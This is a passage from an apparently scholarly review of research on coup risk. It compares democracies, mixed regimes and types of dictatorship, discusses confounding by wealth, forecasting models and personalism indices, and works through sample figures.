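### Democracies and civilian dictatorships

Zhu compares democracies with one kind of dictatorship at a time, while Bell compares them with civilian dictatorships as a group, using several data sets on coups and on limits to executive power. Bell found that democracies faced about as many coup attempts as civilian dictatorships, but that attempts against democracies were nearly twice as likely to succeed. Democracies were also about half as likely to use coup-related repression, which fits Bell's argument that limits on a leader's power reduce both the motive for a coup and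 the means of stopping one.

Zhu's figures don't fit these two results, which together imply that democracies should lose leaders to coups nearly twice as often as civilian dictatorships do. Democracies had 1.2 successful coups per 100 country-years, compared with 1.7 for party-based regimes and 1.3 for monarchies. Attempts succeeded 52 per cent of the time against democracies and 49 per cent of the time against party-based regimes, personalist regimes and monarchies combined. This difference is tiny, although the combined group doesn't quite match Bell's, because some personalist rulers were army officers.

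One possible reason for the conflict is that researchers count failures differently. Including plots as well as overt attempts adds failures, and probably adds more of them in dictatorships, which put more effort into finding conspirators. In the Cline Center's data, successful coups make up 54 per cent of overt attempts, but only 41 per cent of events when conspiracies are included. Bell's finding about success may therefore hold when plots are counted but be much weaker for overt attempts alone.

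The comparison also depends on the period. Nearly two-thirds of the leaders removed by coups between 2000 and mid-2016 led democracies, according to *Turkey's coup attempt was unusual* (2016), a Good Authority article by Bell and Jonathan Powell. Bell and Powell count Thailand in 2014, Egypt in 2013, Honduras in 2009 and Fiji in 2006 among the democracies that fell. The number of coup attempts had dropped since the Cold War, almost entirely because dictatorships were having fewer.

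This is a share of coups, not a rate, so it doesn't show that coups had become more likely in democracies than in dictatorships. If about 60 per cent of the world's governments were democracies in those years, two-thirds of the removals would be only slightly more than expected. It does suggest that the large gap between democracies and dictatorships in Zhu's figures is due in good part to the decades before 1990.

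### Wealth and the coup risk of democracies

Democracies are richer on average than dictatorships, and rich countries have few coups. Wealth is therefore a confounder that can make democracy look safer from coups than it is.

Suppose that rich democracies and rich autocracies both have 0.5 coup attempts per 100 country-years, while poor democracies have 8 and poor autocracies have 5. If 80 per cent of democracies are rich and 80 per cent of autocracies are poor, the average is 2 for democracies and 4.1 for autocracies. The average for democracies is about half as high because more of them are rich, even though rich democracies have the same rate as rich autocracies and poor democracies have a higher rate than poor autocracies.

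Those numbers are invented, but in *An assessment of democratic vulnerability* (2019), Rebecca Schiel found a similar pattern in real data on 165 states between 1950 and 2011. Economic development reduced coup risk in both democracies and autocracies, but at low levels of development democracies were significantly more vulnerable. Schiel's explanation is that a poor democracy cannot coerce its elites as a dictatorship can, has weaker patronage networks, and has little money for public services that might keep people loyal.

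This could explain why earlier researchers disagreed about how democracy relates to coup risk. A sample with many rich democracies will tend to make democracy look protective, while a sample of mostly poor countries may make it look risky. If democracy goes with higher risk in some countries and lower risk in others, the average across all democracies can be near zero.

In the version of Zhu's model that includes the number of past coups, each extra $1,000 of income per person lowers the attempt score by 0.028, while personalist rule raises it by 0.319 compared with party-based rule. A personalist regime would therefore need about $11,000 more income per person than a party-based regime to have the same estimated risk, and a military regime would need about $25,000 more.

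Wealth is an imperfect control because past coups and regime type may both affect it. Coups damage growth and investment, so a country may be poor partly because of its past coups. A regime that respects property and settles disputes peacefully may also become richer as a result. If so, controlling for income hides part of the effect of good institutions on coup risk.

### What survives three million regressions

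By 2016 researchers had proposed about a hundred causes of coups and agreed on very few. Staffan Lindberg and John Clark, who studied Africa, argued in 2008 that democracies are less susceptible because they have more legitimacy. John Londregan and Keith Poole argued in 1990 that poverty is almost a necessary condition for a coup. Jonathan Powell argued in 2012 that the characteristics of the armed forces matter more than the economy.

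One problem was that the studies controlled for different variables. Gassebner and colleagues reviewed 42 studies and found that more than a fifth left out even income, the most commonly used variable. With so much freedom, a researcher can keep changing the controls until the data seem to support a favourite theory.

Gassebner and colleagues therefore used extreme bounds analysis, which runs regressions on many combinations of factors. They tested 66 factors using monthly data on 164 countries from 1952 to 2011. Every regression included seven variables: income, growth, democracy, whether the country had had a coup before, and three terms that track the time since the last one. They then added every possible set of up to three of the other 59 factors, for a total of more than three million regressions.

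A factor passed the test if at least 90 per cent of the distribution of its estimated effects lay on one side of zero, meaning that it seemed nearly always to raise coup risk or nearly always to lower it. One version of the test compared countries within the same region, and the other compared each country with itself at other times.

| Factor | Significant results, within regions | Significant results, within countries | Passed the test |
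|---|---|---|---|
| Government crises (more coups) | 98% | 97% | Both times |
| Purges (more coups) | 76% | 83% | Both times |
| Economic growth (fewer coups) | 79% | 69% | Both times |
| Secure property rights (fewer coups) | 68% | 83% | Both times |
| Previous coup (more coups) | 99% | 73% | Within regions only |
| Income per person | 22% | 38% | Neither time |
| Democracy | 1% | 20% | Neither time |

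Democracy was almost useless as a predictor of coup attempts. In the comparison within regions, it seemed on average to raise the monthly risk of an attempt by about 0.04 percentage points, where the typical monthly risk is about 0.4 per cent. Within countries, positive and negative estimates were almost evenly balanced. Income was a better predictor but still not a reliable one, which counts against the view that poverty is nearly a necessary condition for coups.

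Dating errors do not explain these results, because Gassebner and colleagues recoded the years with coups so that the label describes the government in power when the plotters acted. Most data sets record whether a country was a democracy at the end of the year, and a coup earlier in the year may have changed the answer by then. The previous year's label can also describe the wrong government. In Fiji, for example, an election in April 1987 brought in a new government, and coups followed in May and September, so the 1986 label would describe the government before the election.

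Countries with secure property rights had fewer coups, and so did countries in mostly democratic regions. The property rights finding fits the idea that plotters consider how much they stand to gain, since control of the state is more valuable where property is insecure. But the property rights data include less than a third as many observations as the democracy data, and the countries with the best data may not be typical.

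Repressive governments had more coups, although fear of punishment should deter plotters. Purges were also associated with more coups. This seems to conflict with Sudduth's finding that dictators purge when they are relatively safe, but a count of purges across all countries combines well-timed purges with reckless ones. Leaders may also repress and purge because they have already learned of a plot.

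No characteristic of the armed forces passed. That seems to contradict *Coups and Conflict* (Powell 2012), which found that coup-proofing is effective at preventing coups. But the leaders who work hardest at coup-proofing may be those most at risk of a coup. If a threatened leader divides the army and this lowers his risk to the average, the data will show a divided army and an average risk, and dividing the army will seem to have had no effect.

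### What the test could not detect

Gassebner and colleagues stress that their test is strict and that a factor may matter even if it fails. They report correlations and make no claim about cause. Two features of the design make an effect of regime type especially hard to find.

Democracy is a yes-or-no variable in their data, so the test cannot detect a risk that peaks in the middle of the scale, among mixed regimes. In a hypothetical set of 100 countries, thirty are full autocracies with 3 coup attempts per 100 country-years, thirty are consolidated democracies with 1, and forty are mixed regimes with 6. If ten of the mixed regimes count as dictatorships and thirty as democracies, the dictatorships average 3.75 and the democracies 3.5. The two averages are almost the same, even though the mixed regimes have six times the risk of the consolidated democracies.

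A yes-or-no measure also groups all dictatorships together, so the test leaves out the differences among them. Those differences are larger than the difference between the average dictatorship and the average democracy. In Zhu's data, military regimes have seven times as many coup attempts per year as monarchies.

The other difficulty is that every regression controls for past coups. If a type of regime causes coups, countries with it will accumulate them, and the regression will attribute some of the later risk to that record instead of the regime. Suppose military rule raises the yearly risk from 3 to 9 per cent. After ten years, most military regimes will have had a recent attempt and most civilian ones will not. Among countries with a recent attempt, military rule will seem to matter less than it does.

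Leaving past coups out has the opposite drawback. Some countries are prone to coups for reasons that nobody has measured, and without the control, the estimated effect of regime type includes this extra risk. This is why Zhu's estimates fall so far when the model includes the time since the last coup. The raw rates probably exaggerate the effect of military and personalist rule, and the most heavily adjusted estimates may understate it. This suggests that the yearly risk is between 1.3 and 2.4 times as high in personalist regimes as in party-based ones, though the true effect could lie outside that range.

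The test also included a variable for whether the chief executive was a military officer, which failed. This does not necessarily contradict Zhu's result for military regimes, because an officer can also lead a personalist regime or an elected government, so the variable does not measure rule by the officer corps. Controlling for the time since the last coup probably also weakened the variable's association with coups, since many of these leaders had recently taken power in a coup.

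### Why the findings on democracy differ

Much of the disagreement about democracies' coup risk comes from which dictatorships they are compared with. In Zhu's data, democracies have 2.3 coup attempts per 100 country-years and all dictatorships together have 6.1. Excluding military regimes and the "other" group lowers the figure for dictatorships to 4.3, and excluding personalist regimes as well lowers it to 3.0. The rate for democracies is therefore well under half, about half, or nearly four-fifths of the rate for dictatorships, depending on which regimes are included. After adjustment for income and other factors, the gap between democracies and party-based regimes disappears.

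Bell's comparison leaves out military regimes, the type most prone to coups, which removes part of the gap between democracies and autocracies. If wealth and other measured factors explain the rest, the result is compatible with democracies' low raw coup rate. Zhu's figures give little support to the separate finding that coup attempts are more likely to succeed against democracies. Gassebner and colleagues cannot settle that question, since they counted attempts and did not examine which ones succeeded.

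Comparisons also depend on which democracies a researcher includes. Good Authority reported that about half of the coup attempts against democracies in the decade before July 2016 came within six months of a national election. Officers and politicians in many of these countries evidently did not accept that an election should decide who governs, whereas in a consolidated democracy they do, almost by definition. The failed Turkish attempt of July 2016 was unusual because it came nearly two years after a presidential election and targeted a popular leader.

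Courts may also affect coup risk. Schiel (2018), in *The Conditionality of Vulnerability*, found that coup risk in democracies was lower where the judiciary was stronger, and that democracies with weak courts were more vulnerable than autocracies. A strong court gives the losers of a political dispute an alternative to turning to the army. It may also be a sign that the main political forces had already agreed to settle disputes by law, in which case that agreement does more than the court to keep the army out of politics.

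The evidence is therefore consistent with consolidated democracies being very safe from coups, but it does not show that democracy makes them safe. Most of these democracies are rich, and Schiel finds that wealth protects autocracies too. New and poor democracies also hold elections and limit their leaders, yet they seem at least as exposed to coups as dictatorships with similar incomes.

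## Forecasting models and the risk in mixed regimes

Some forecasting models use finer categories than democracy and dictatorship, so they can detect a risk that peaks between the two. *A Global Model for Forecasting Political Instability* (Goldstone, Bates and colleagues, 2010) describes a model built for the Political Instability Task Force, a research group funded by the CIA. The model forecasts civil wars, the breakdown of democracies and other upheavals two years ahead. Its strongest predictor is regime type, and by far the riskiest type is a partly democratic government with bitterly divided politics.

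### Five kinds of regime

Very different governments can end up in the middle of the Polity scale, so Goldstone and colleagues set the total score aside and used two of its components. One describes how open the contest for chief executive is, and the other how competitive political participation is. Together they give five categories:

- A full autocracy has no real contest for the top office and represses political participation, as in North Korea or Saudi Arabia.
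- A partial autocracy either holds competitive elections but tightly restricts participation, as South Africa did under apartheid, or allows a good deal of participation but no real contest for the top office, as in Jordan.
- A partial democracy without factionalism chooses its chief executive in competitive elections, but the elections are flawed or participation is not fully open.
- A partial democracy with factionalism has the same institutions, but rival blocs refuse to compromise and use national politics to benefit their own members. Goldstone and colleagues give the example of Thailand before the coup of 2006.
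- A full democracy combines free and fair elections with open, well-established participation.

### Matching unstable countries with stable ones

Instability rarely begins in a given country in a given year. Goldstone and colleagues found 141 episodes between 1955 and 2003 in countries with more than 500,000 people, or about one for every 50 country-years. They therefore borrowed a method that medical researchers use for rare diseases. For each country where instability began, they randomly selected three countries from the same region that had stayed stable. If instability began in an African country in 1969, for example, the controls were three countries in sub-Saharan Africa with no instability from 1965 to 1971. They compared all four countries as they had been in 1967, two years before the onset.

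Besides regime type, the model includes infant mortality, armed conflict in at least four neighbouring states, and state discrimination against a minority. Each regime type has a coefficient, and e raised to that coefficient is the odds ratio. For a partial democracy with factionalism, the coefficient is 5.06 and the odds ratio is about 157.

That figure is for "adverse regime change", the outcome closest to a coup, and is based on 49 onsets and 147 controls. The table gives odds ratios relative to full autocracy, with 95 per cent intervals in brackets, and includes civil war for comparison.

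| Regime type | Adverse regime change | Civil war |
|---|---|---|
| Full autocracy | 1 | 1 |
| Partial autocracy | 17 (3 to 94) | 7 (2 to 24) |
| Partial democracy with factionalism | 157 (21 to 1,164) | 29 (7 to 118) |
| Partial democracy without factionalism | 13 (2 to 80) | 2.7 (0.6 to 12) |
| Full democracy | 3.5 (0.4 to 30) | 1.7 (0.3 to 10) |

The figures for full democracy are not statistically significant, since both intervals include 1.

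Even with an odds ratio of 157, a factional democracy may be unlikely to fall in a given year. If a full autocracy had a 0.1 per cent chance of an adverse regime change that year, the chance in a factional democracy would be about 14 per cent.

The ratio is also very imprecise, probably because few of the 49 onsets came from full autocracies, which are the baseline for every figure in the table. For example, if 80 full autocracies in the sample stayed stable and 2 had onsets, while 5 factional democracies stayed stable and 20 had onsets, the odds ratio would be 160. One more onset among the full autocracies would lower it to 107, and one fewer would raise it to 320.

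### Why many coups do not count

An adverse regime change is usually a fall of at least six points on the Polity scale within three years. The category also includes the collapse of the central state, a contested secession or break-up, and a takeover by radical revolutionaries, as in Iran in 1979. Military coups normally qualify when they overthrow an established democracy, but usually not when they replace one dictator with another, because the score then hardly changes.

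The list of 141 episodes omits Bolivia, the country with the most coup attempts, and Venezuela, which had 13. But it includes Czechoslovakia in 1968, when Soviet-led forces invaded, and South Korea in October 1972, when President Park Chung-hee seized extra powers in a self-coup.

Full autocracies look safe partly because of how adverse regime change is defined. The Polity scale stops at −10, so a government that already scores −5 or lower cannot fall the six points that would count. Most full autocracies can have an adverse regime change only through state collapse, break-up or revolution, so palace coups are not counted, however often they happen.

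Comparisons among democracies avoid this problem, since any democracy can become less democratic. The odds of an adverse regime change are about 12 times as high in partial democracies with factionalism as in those without, and about 45 times as high as in full democracies. Those ratios are imprecise too, and they also count cases where elected leaders dismantled democracy themselves. They are still better evidence about coups against elected governments than the figure of 157, but they cannot show whether mixed regimes have more coups than dictatorships.

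The civil war results also avoid the problem, because a full autocracy, like any other government, can have a civil war. Partial autocracies and factional democracies still have clearly higher odds of civil war. But rebels usually start civil wars, while insiders carry out coups, and a government that is weak against one group may be strong against the other.

### Violence in the definition of factionalism

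A different objection, from Vreeland's *The Effect of Political Regime on Civil War* (2008), is that researchers who use Polity's code for factional competition to predict civil war are partly using violence to predict violence. Under Polity's coding rules, factional competition is intense, hostile and often violent, and in extreme cases may take the form of rival governments or civil war.

Goldstone and colleagues replied by adding separate measures of civil violence and protest to their model. If the factional label had only reflected existing unrest, its odds ratio should have dropped sharply, but it hardly changed. They concluded that the danger comes from polarised relations among political elites under partly democratic institutions, not from violence itself.

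The reply is fairly convincing on that point, but it does not rule out hindsight bias. A coder who knows that a democracy collapsed in 1973 may be more likely to describe its politics in 1971 as factional. Controlling for riots and protests in 1971 would not correct for this bias.

Marshall and Cole, two of the researchers behind Polity, later reviewed every period of factionalism from 1955 to 2018. They report in *Societal-System Analytics and the Problem of Factionalism in Emerging (and Declining) Democracies* that nearly two-thirds of these periods led to instability. In the rest, the government contained the conflict or the country moved towards a more settled democracy. They also suggest that factionalism could lead to a coup if deadlock between hostile blocs provokes the army to remove an elected government.

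Marshall and Cole add that, under Polity's rules, factionalism cannot occur in a fully institutionalised autocracy, because repression keeps the opposition from organising openly. They think the same divisions often exist there but stay hidden. A dictatorship could therefore be as divided as a factional democracy without being labelled factional.

### How well the forecasts held up

Goldstone and colleagues tested how well their model would have forecast instability from 1995 to 2004. For each year, they estimated the coefficients from earlier data only and ranked every eligible country by risk. Of the 21 onsets of instability in that decade, 18 occurred in countries they had ranked in the top fifth.

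Most of the warnings were still false alarms. The top fifth contained 251 country-years, and instability followed in only 18 of them, or about 7 per cent. The model is useful for deciding which countries to watch, but not for predicting that a particular government is about to fall.

The test was also easier than a real forecast. The researchers re-estimated the coefficients for each year, but they had chosen the variables and the five regime categories using data up to 2003, which already included 17 of the 21 onsets.

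In *The Future is a Moving Target*, Bowlsby, Chenoweth and colleagues (2019) found that the model's accuracy varied a good deal over time, peaked in 1995–2004 and was relatively poor afterwards. They found that the Arab uprisings, which broke out in autocracies that the model would have rated as fairly safe, accounted for only part of the decline. They conclude that the causes of instability change over time, and that a good forecast is weak evidence for the theory behind it.

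A newer model, from Baillie, Howe and colleagues' *Explainable models for forecasting the emergence of political instability* (2021), uses only three predictors: the Polity category, infant mortality and the number of years since the last episode of instability. They kept it small to avoid overfitting, which happens when a model learns chance patterns in past data that will not recur, and tested it on years they had not used to build it. On a measure that rewards catching real cases without many false alarms, its one-year forecast scored 0.108, compared with about 0.02 for a random ranking, so it is much better than guessing but far from reliable.

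Baillie and colleagues found that regime type was a strong predictor of instability in some circumstances and a weak one in others, where infant mortality mattered more. They tried to forecast each kind of instability separately, but there were too few cases and the results were poor. Their published model therefore combines coups with civil wars and mass killings, so it cannot show which regimes are prone to coups specifically.

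### Models that forecast coups

Cebotari, Chueca-Montuenga and colleagues (2024), economists at the International Monetary Fund, built a model that forecasts only coups. *Political Fragility* uses the Powell and Thyne list, counting both failed and successful attempts, and 55 possible predictors for 192 countries. The model is a random forest, which averages the answers of many decision trees. Each tree is a series of simple questions, such as whether growth was below 2 per cent. Unlike a model that fits a straight line, a random forest can detect a risk that rises towards the middle of a scale and then falls.

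Cebotari and colleagues trained the model on data from 1970 to 2019 and tested it on 2020 to 2022. Ten countries had coup attempts in the test period, and all but Myanmar were among the 25 that the model rated most at risk. Given one country-year with a coup attempt and one without, the model gives the one with the attempt a higher risk score about 88 per cent of the time. They note that the model is better at identifying fragile countries than at predicting when a coup will happen.

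The strongest predictors were a young population, a recent coup, low income and weak growth. Risk was generally higher under more autocratic governments, but it was low under both the most autocratic and the most liberal ones. This is the pattern one would expect if mixed regimes were the most exposed, and here the outcome is coup attempts rather than a fall in the Polity score.

Sub-Saharan Africa did not fit the pattern, because coup attempts there generally took place under the most autocratic governments. The region accounts for about 70 per cent of all attempts since 2000, so a rule that strict autocracies are safe would poorly predict where coups happen now. Like the regressions of Gassebner and colleagues, the model shows only correlations.

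In 2026, master's students at the London School of Economics reached a similar conclusion about mixed regimes. Their summary, *Can We Predict Which Countries Are Most at Risk of a Coup?*, covers 150 countries from 1980 to 2024. Military influence in government was the strongest predictor, more than six times as important as the next variable. A coup in the previous five years raised the predicted risk by about 10 percentage points.

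The importance of military influence fits the high rate of coup attempts against military regimes in Zhu's data. As evidence of a cause, it has the same weakness, because soldiers often gained their influence through an earlier coup.

The students describe mixed regimes as disproportionately vulnerable to coups, and they too blame weak legitimacy combined with weak repression. In their data, rising poverty and higher military spending were associated with a larger increase in coup risk in mixed regimes than in democracies or autocracies. The summary does not give a coup rate for each type, so it is unclear how much more vulnerable mixed regimes are. It also treats "anocracy" and "electoral autocracy" as the same thing, although the two terms come from different classifications.

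In the LSE model, stronger judicial limits on the executive went with a higher risk of coups, which conflicts with Schiel's earlier finding that democracies with strong courts were safer. The students suggest that, where power is concentrated, rulers often use the courts against their opponents. Both results could be right, because Schiel studied democracies and the LSE sample includes every kind of regime.

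The model's scores are also better read as a ranking than as literal probabilities. It gave Haiti a score of about 0.3 in 2024, which the students call relatively low, but a true yearly chance of 30 per cent would be about seven times the average rate since 1950.

### Why most coups happen outside democracies

Over 90 per cent of coups took place under non-democratic governments, according to the LSE summary. Cebotari and colleagues give a similar figure, close to 92 per cent of attempts since 1950. Yet Bell found about as many attempts against democracies as against civilian dictatorships, and Gassebner and colleagues found that democracy barely helped to predict them.

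Part of the explanation is that these figures are shares of coups, not rates. But if non-democracies accounted for 70 per cent of country-years and 92 per cent of coup attempts, their rate of attempts would still be about five times that of democracies.

The definition of democracy explains much more. Zhu and the IMF economists used the same list of 491 coup attempts, but Zhu classed about a quarter of them as attempts against democracies and the IMF economists only about 8 per cent. So roughly 80 attempts were against governments that count as democracies in one study and autocracies in the other. Many of these governments were probably new or flawed democracies. A strict definition leaves them out, which makes democracy look very safe.

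Some of the difference may also come from when in the year regimes are classified. Cebotari and colleagues report that 53 per cent of attempts against autocracies succeeded, compared with just under 50 per cent of all attempts. If both figures are right, at most about one in five attempts against democracies succeeded, compared with about half in Zhu's data. The low figure would make sense if the IMF labels describe each country at the end of the year, because a democracy that a coup had turned into an autocracy would then be counted as an autocracy.

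The remaining difference arises largely because the 90 per cent figure covers every dictatorship, including military regimes, and is not adjusted for income or past coups, whereas the comparisons by Bell and by Gassebner and colleagues were both narrower. The figure describes where coups have happened, but does not show how much safer a particular country would be if it became a democracy.

### Being mixed and being in transition

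Many countries are in the middle of the democracy scale only because they are moving from one end to the other. Their risk could come from their mix of democratic and autocratic institutions, which may last for decades, or from the upheaval of changing those institutions, which should be temporary.

Cho (2015), in *The Armed Forces and the Fate of Emerging Democracies*, tried to separate the effect of democratising from the effect of a country's level of democracy, using data on 151 countries from 1950 to 2007. Cho counted a country as democratising if its Polity score had risen by at least six points in three years. The statistical model also included the country's level of democracy and its square, which allows the risk to rise and then fall as that level increases.

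According to Cho's coefficients, coup risk peaks almost exactly in the middle of the scale from autocracy to democracy. With everything else equal, the odds of a coup attempt there are about three times those at the autocratic end and about four times those at the democratic end. Democratisation multiplies the odds by a further 1.9, so a mixed regime that has just democratised is at greater risk than a stable one.

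The effect of democratisation also appears when Cho compares each country with itself at other times, so lasting features such as geography or colonial history cannot explain it. The effect is smaller, about 1.5 times the odds, when Cho uses the Powell and Thyne list of coups.

The evidence that coup risk peaks in the middle of the regime scale is weaker. Cho controls for military rule but not for personalist rule, so some of the risk there may come from personalist dictatorships that score in the middle. The within-country comparison also omits the squared term, so it does not test whether a country's own risk is highest when it scores in the middle.

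Cho estimates that a first multiparty election roughly doubles the chance of a coup attempt. The estimate includes elections that dictatorships hold without becoming democracies. The table shows how often coups occurred in the early years of new democracies.

| Year of the new democracy | Democracies still in existence | Coups | Rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 122 | 6 | 5% |
| 2 | 119 | 20 | 17% |
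| 3 | 107 | 16 | 15% |
| 4 | 96 | 7 | 7% |
| 5 | 84 | 8 | 10% |
| 6 | 77 | 4 | 5% |
| 7 | 70 | 4 | 6% |
| 8 | 63 | 1 | 2% |

The risk for democracies is highest in their second and third years, when it is close to the rate for military regimes in Zhu's data. The average risk then declines, but this does not prove that each democracy becomes safer with age. The most fragile democracies collapse early and leave the sample, which would lower the average even if none of the survivors had become stronger.

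Cho's explanation is that democratisation starts a contest for power before institutions are strong enough to enforce promises. A new government may promise to protect the generals' budget and jobs. But it also needs votes, which it can win by promising public services and reform, and it fears that officers will side with its rivals. Officers who expect the government to break its word have a reason to act first. In Mauritania in 2008, for example, an elected president dismissed the generals who had helped him into office, and they overthrew him.

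Moving away from democracy may be dangerous too. The LSE students found that declines in electoral democracy were strongly associated with higher coup risk, especially in mixed regimes, and that rapid political and economic change predicted coups better than long-run conditions did. If both results are right, the danger may lie in changing the rules, whether toward democracy or away from it. But a decline is harder to interpret, because a leader who already fears a coup may respond by restricting elections and the opposition.

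The risk of a transition also depends on the previous regime. Marshall and Cole found that democracies were more stable after one-party rule than after military rule. They call their analysis preliminary, and fewer one-party states may have had coup-prone armies to begin with.

Cho found that new democracies were less likely to have a coup where the former dictator had divided the armed forces into rival units. Cho suggests that officers in a divided army disagree about whether to accept democracy, so the new government can find allies among them and dismiss its opponents, and plotters must expect other units to resist. Cho found no clear sign that new democracies had more coups where the dictator had bought the army's loyalty with money or filled it with members of a favoured ethnic group.

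## What happens to coup risk when power shifts inside a regime

The personalism index of Geddes, Wright and Frantz lets researchers track a dictator year by year as he takes power from his allies. Studies of power inside dictatorships suggest that the kind of coup a leader faces depends on how much he shares power. They also show that surviving a coup attempt often helps him take more power.

### How the personalism index works

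The index is based on eight questions about each dictatorship in each year from 1946 to 2010. Escribà-Folch and Timoneda's *Personalism in Dictatorships* divides the questions into two groups of four. A "yes" to any question points to greater personal power.

| Area | What the coders look for |
|---|---|
| Security forces | The leader personally controls the security services |
| Security forces | The leader has created a paramilitary unit, presidential guard or other force loyal to himself |
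| Security forces | The leader promotes loyal officers or members of his own group, or forces other officers to retire |
| Security forces | The leader jails or kills officers from other groups without a fair trial |
| Party and government | Access to high office depends on personal loyalty to the leader |
| Party and government | The leader founded a new support party after taking power |
| Party and government | The leader chooses the members of the party's executive committee |
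| Party and government | The party has no executive committee, or the committee merely approves the leader's decisions |

Simply counting the "yes" answers would treat all eight items as equally informative. The index instead uses a two-parameter item response model, a method best known from educational testing, where it estimates a student's ability from right and wrong answers. For each item,

probability of a "yes" = 1 / (1 + e^(−a(θ − b)))

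where θ is the dictator's personal power that year, which nobody can observe directly. The number b is the level of power at which a "yes" becomes as likely as a "no", and a measures how sharply the answer depends on power.

Suppose two items both have a b of 1, but the first has an a of 2 and the second an a of 0.5. On the first item, the chance of a "yes" is 12 per cent for a dictator with a θ of 0 and 88 per cent for one with a θ of 2. On the second, the chances are 38 and 62 per cent, so a "yes" on that item is much weaker evidence of how powerful the dictator is. The model estimates a, b and θ together from the pattern of answers and gives more weight to items with a high a. Two dictators with four "yes" answers each can therefore get different scores. The published index runs from 0 to 1.

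Earlier researchers sometimes used a leader's time in office as a sign of personal power. That is circular in a study of coups, because a successful coup ends the leader's time in office. Others used Polity's rating of limits on the executive. Escribà-Folch and Timoneda criticise this rating because it varies little and captures only formal limits.

A related weakness of the index is that several of its items, such as purges and presidential guards, are also forms of coup-proofing. A dictator may adopt them out of fear of a coup, so a rising score can be a sign of danger as well as of strength.

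### From reshuffling coups to assassination

*Reshaping the Threat Environment*, a 2022 paper by John Chin, Abel Escribà-Folch, Wonjun Song and Joseph Wright, treats personalism as a matter of degree and studies how elites tried to remove dictators in all autocracies from 1946 to 2010. According to PoliSciData's short summary of the paper, *Personalized Autocracies Force Elites Into Deadlier Tactics*, the main threat to the dictator changes as personalism rises. At low levels, insiders use reshuffling coups. At middle levels, reshuffling becomes harder and regime-change coups become the main threat. At the highest levels, even a well-coordinated coup is too risky, and the leader's rivals increasingly turn to assassination.

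This order makes sense given what each method requires. A reshuffling coup needs senior allies who still command troops and trust one another. A dictator weakens these allies when he takes over promotions and builds his own guard. The remaining plotters are more likely to be people outside the ruling coalition, who have little reason to preserve it. Once the leader has informers and loyal units everywhere, any plot with many members is likely to leak, but an assassination can succeed with very few people.

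A change in method does not show that the leader is safer overall. Suppose a dictatorship with a low score has 3 reshuffling attempts and 1 regime-change attempt per 100 country-years, while one with a middling score has 1 reshuffling attempt and 3 regime-change attempts. The mix differs, but the total is 4 in both. Coup counts can also fall while the leader remains in just as much danger, because they leave out killings by a lone bodyguard.

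Studies that use fixed regime labels find a similar pattern. Aksoy, Carter and Wright (2015), in *Terrorism In Dictatorships*, report that personalist dictators are relatively immune to successful reshuffling coups, while military regimes are more prone to them. Because this result concerns successful coups, insiders under personalist rule may attempt coups less often, fail more often, or both.

### What parties and legislatures prevent

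A dictator can prevent reshuffling coups by making his allies too weak to attempt one. He can also give them a secure share of power, so they have less reason to try. Kim and Sudduth tested the second method in 118 countries from 1946 to 2010.

They looked mainly at support parties, which exist to back the regime or its leader, and at legislatures. Both are common. Sudduth's *Dictators beware! Creating nominally democratic institutions won't prevent your overthrow* reports ruling parties in about 73 per cent of autocratic country-years and legislatures in about 78 per cent.

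The main model controls for income, growth, population, period, the leader's background and time since the last coup. In this model, a support party is associated with a drop in the yearly chance of a reshuffling attempt from 3.9 to 1.9 per cent. A legislature has a similar effect. Neither has a statistically significant effect on regime-change attempts.

Kim and Sudduth then repeated the analysis on matched data. They grouped country-years that were similar in income, past coups and other measured variables, and dropped those with no close counterpart. The table gives odds ratios from the matched data, where 1 means no difference in odds from country-years without the institution.

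| Institution | Reshuffling attempts | Regime-change attempts |
|---|---|---|
| Any support party | 0.50 | 0.83 |
| Party independent of the leader | 0.24 | 0.73 |
| Party with local branches | 0.48 | 0.74 |
| Party that began as a violent revolutionary movement | 0.44 (not significant) | 1.22 |
| Any legislature | 0.55 | 0.91 |
| Legislature without opposition parties | 0.34 | 0.89 |
| Legislature with opposition parties | 0.78 (not significant) | 0.94 |

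None of the figures for regime-change attempts is statistically significant.

A party counts as independent if its executive committee has some autonomy from the leader. Coders judge this mainly by whether committee members discuss alternatives and disagree about policy. Independent parties are associated with about three-quarters lower odds of a reshuffling attempt, compared with half for support parties in general. The 95 per cent ranges for the odds ratios overlap (0.13 to 0.45 for independent parties and 0.35 to 0.71 for all support parties), so the extra benefit of independence is plausible but not certain.

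The Chinese Communist Party under Deng Xiaoping is an example of a more independent party. In the 1980s the Politburo Standing Committee, the party's top decision-making group, began to meet weekly. From 1987 the full Politburo met monthly, and new rules required the general secretary to report to it on the Standing Committee's work. The leadership had no such routine under Mao.

Independence also helps resolve an apparent contradiction between the two ways of measuring power. A leader who founds a party scores higher on the personalism index, because he can use the party to sideline the people who brought him to power. In Kim and Sudduth's data, the same party counts as an institution that protects him from his allies. A party can do either, depending on whether its committee can refuse his demands.

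Chin and colleagues associate low personalism with reshuffling coups, but Kim and Sudduth find the fewest such attempts where the party is independent, which should also mean low personalism. These findings seem to conflict, possibly because a low personalism score can describe either a military junta or a ruling party with a working committee. Insiders are strong in both, but only the party gives them a peaceful way to restrain or replace the leader.

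Kim and Sudduth's results for military leaders support this explanation. Other things being equal, the odds of a reshuffling attempt are about 5.5 times as high against a leader with a military background as against a civilian one. The odds of a regime-change attempt are almost the same for both. This fits Geddes's finding that most coups in military regimes are reshuffling coups.

Income has the opposite pattern. Doubling income per person is associated with about a fifth lower odds of a regime-change attempt, but it has no clear effect on reshuffling attempts. Studies that combine the two kinds of coup will tend to find that income has a weak effect, which may partly explain why it failed Gassebner and colleagues' test.

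### How far to trust the difference

Dictators may create parties because they already feel threatened. Kim and Sudduth point out that this would make parties look less effective than they are, so it cannot easily explain the lower risk of reshuffling attempts. They also compared each country with its own average over time and found results consistent with their main ones. This makes it less likely that lasting national differences, such as geography or colonial history, explain the pattern.

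The coding rules are a bigger concern, because they count a failed coup by junior officers against a civilian dictator as attempted regime change. Many dictators with strong parties are civilians, so some failed plots against them may be coded this way partly because the dictator was a civilian. That would exaggerate the difference between the table's two columns. Kim and Sudduth found the same pattern when they looked only at successful coups, which are easier to classify, so the coding rules probably do not account for all of it.

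The claim that parties do nothing to prevent regime-change coups is weaker. A statistically insignificant result may only mean that the data are too noisy to reveal an effect, so Kim and Sudduth also tested whether the effect was small enough to call negligible. The average yearly chance of a regime-change attempt in their sample was about 4.2 per cent. They defined a meaningful effect as one that cut this chance by at least 80 per cent, or about 3.4 percentage points. The 90 per cent confidence intervals for parties and legislatures excluded a reduction that large, so Kim and Sudduth concluded that the effects were negligible.

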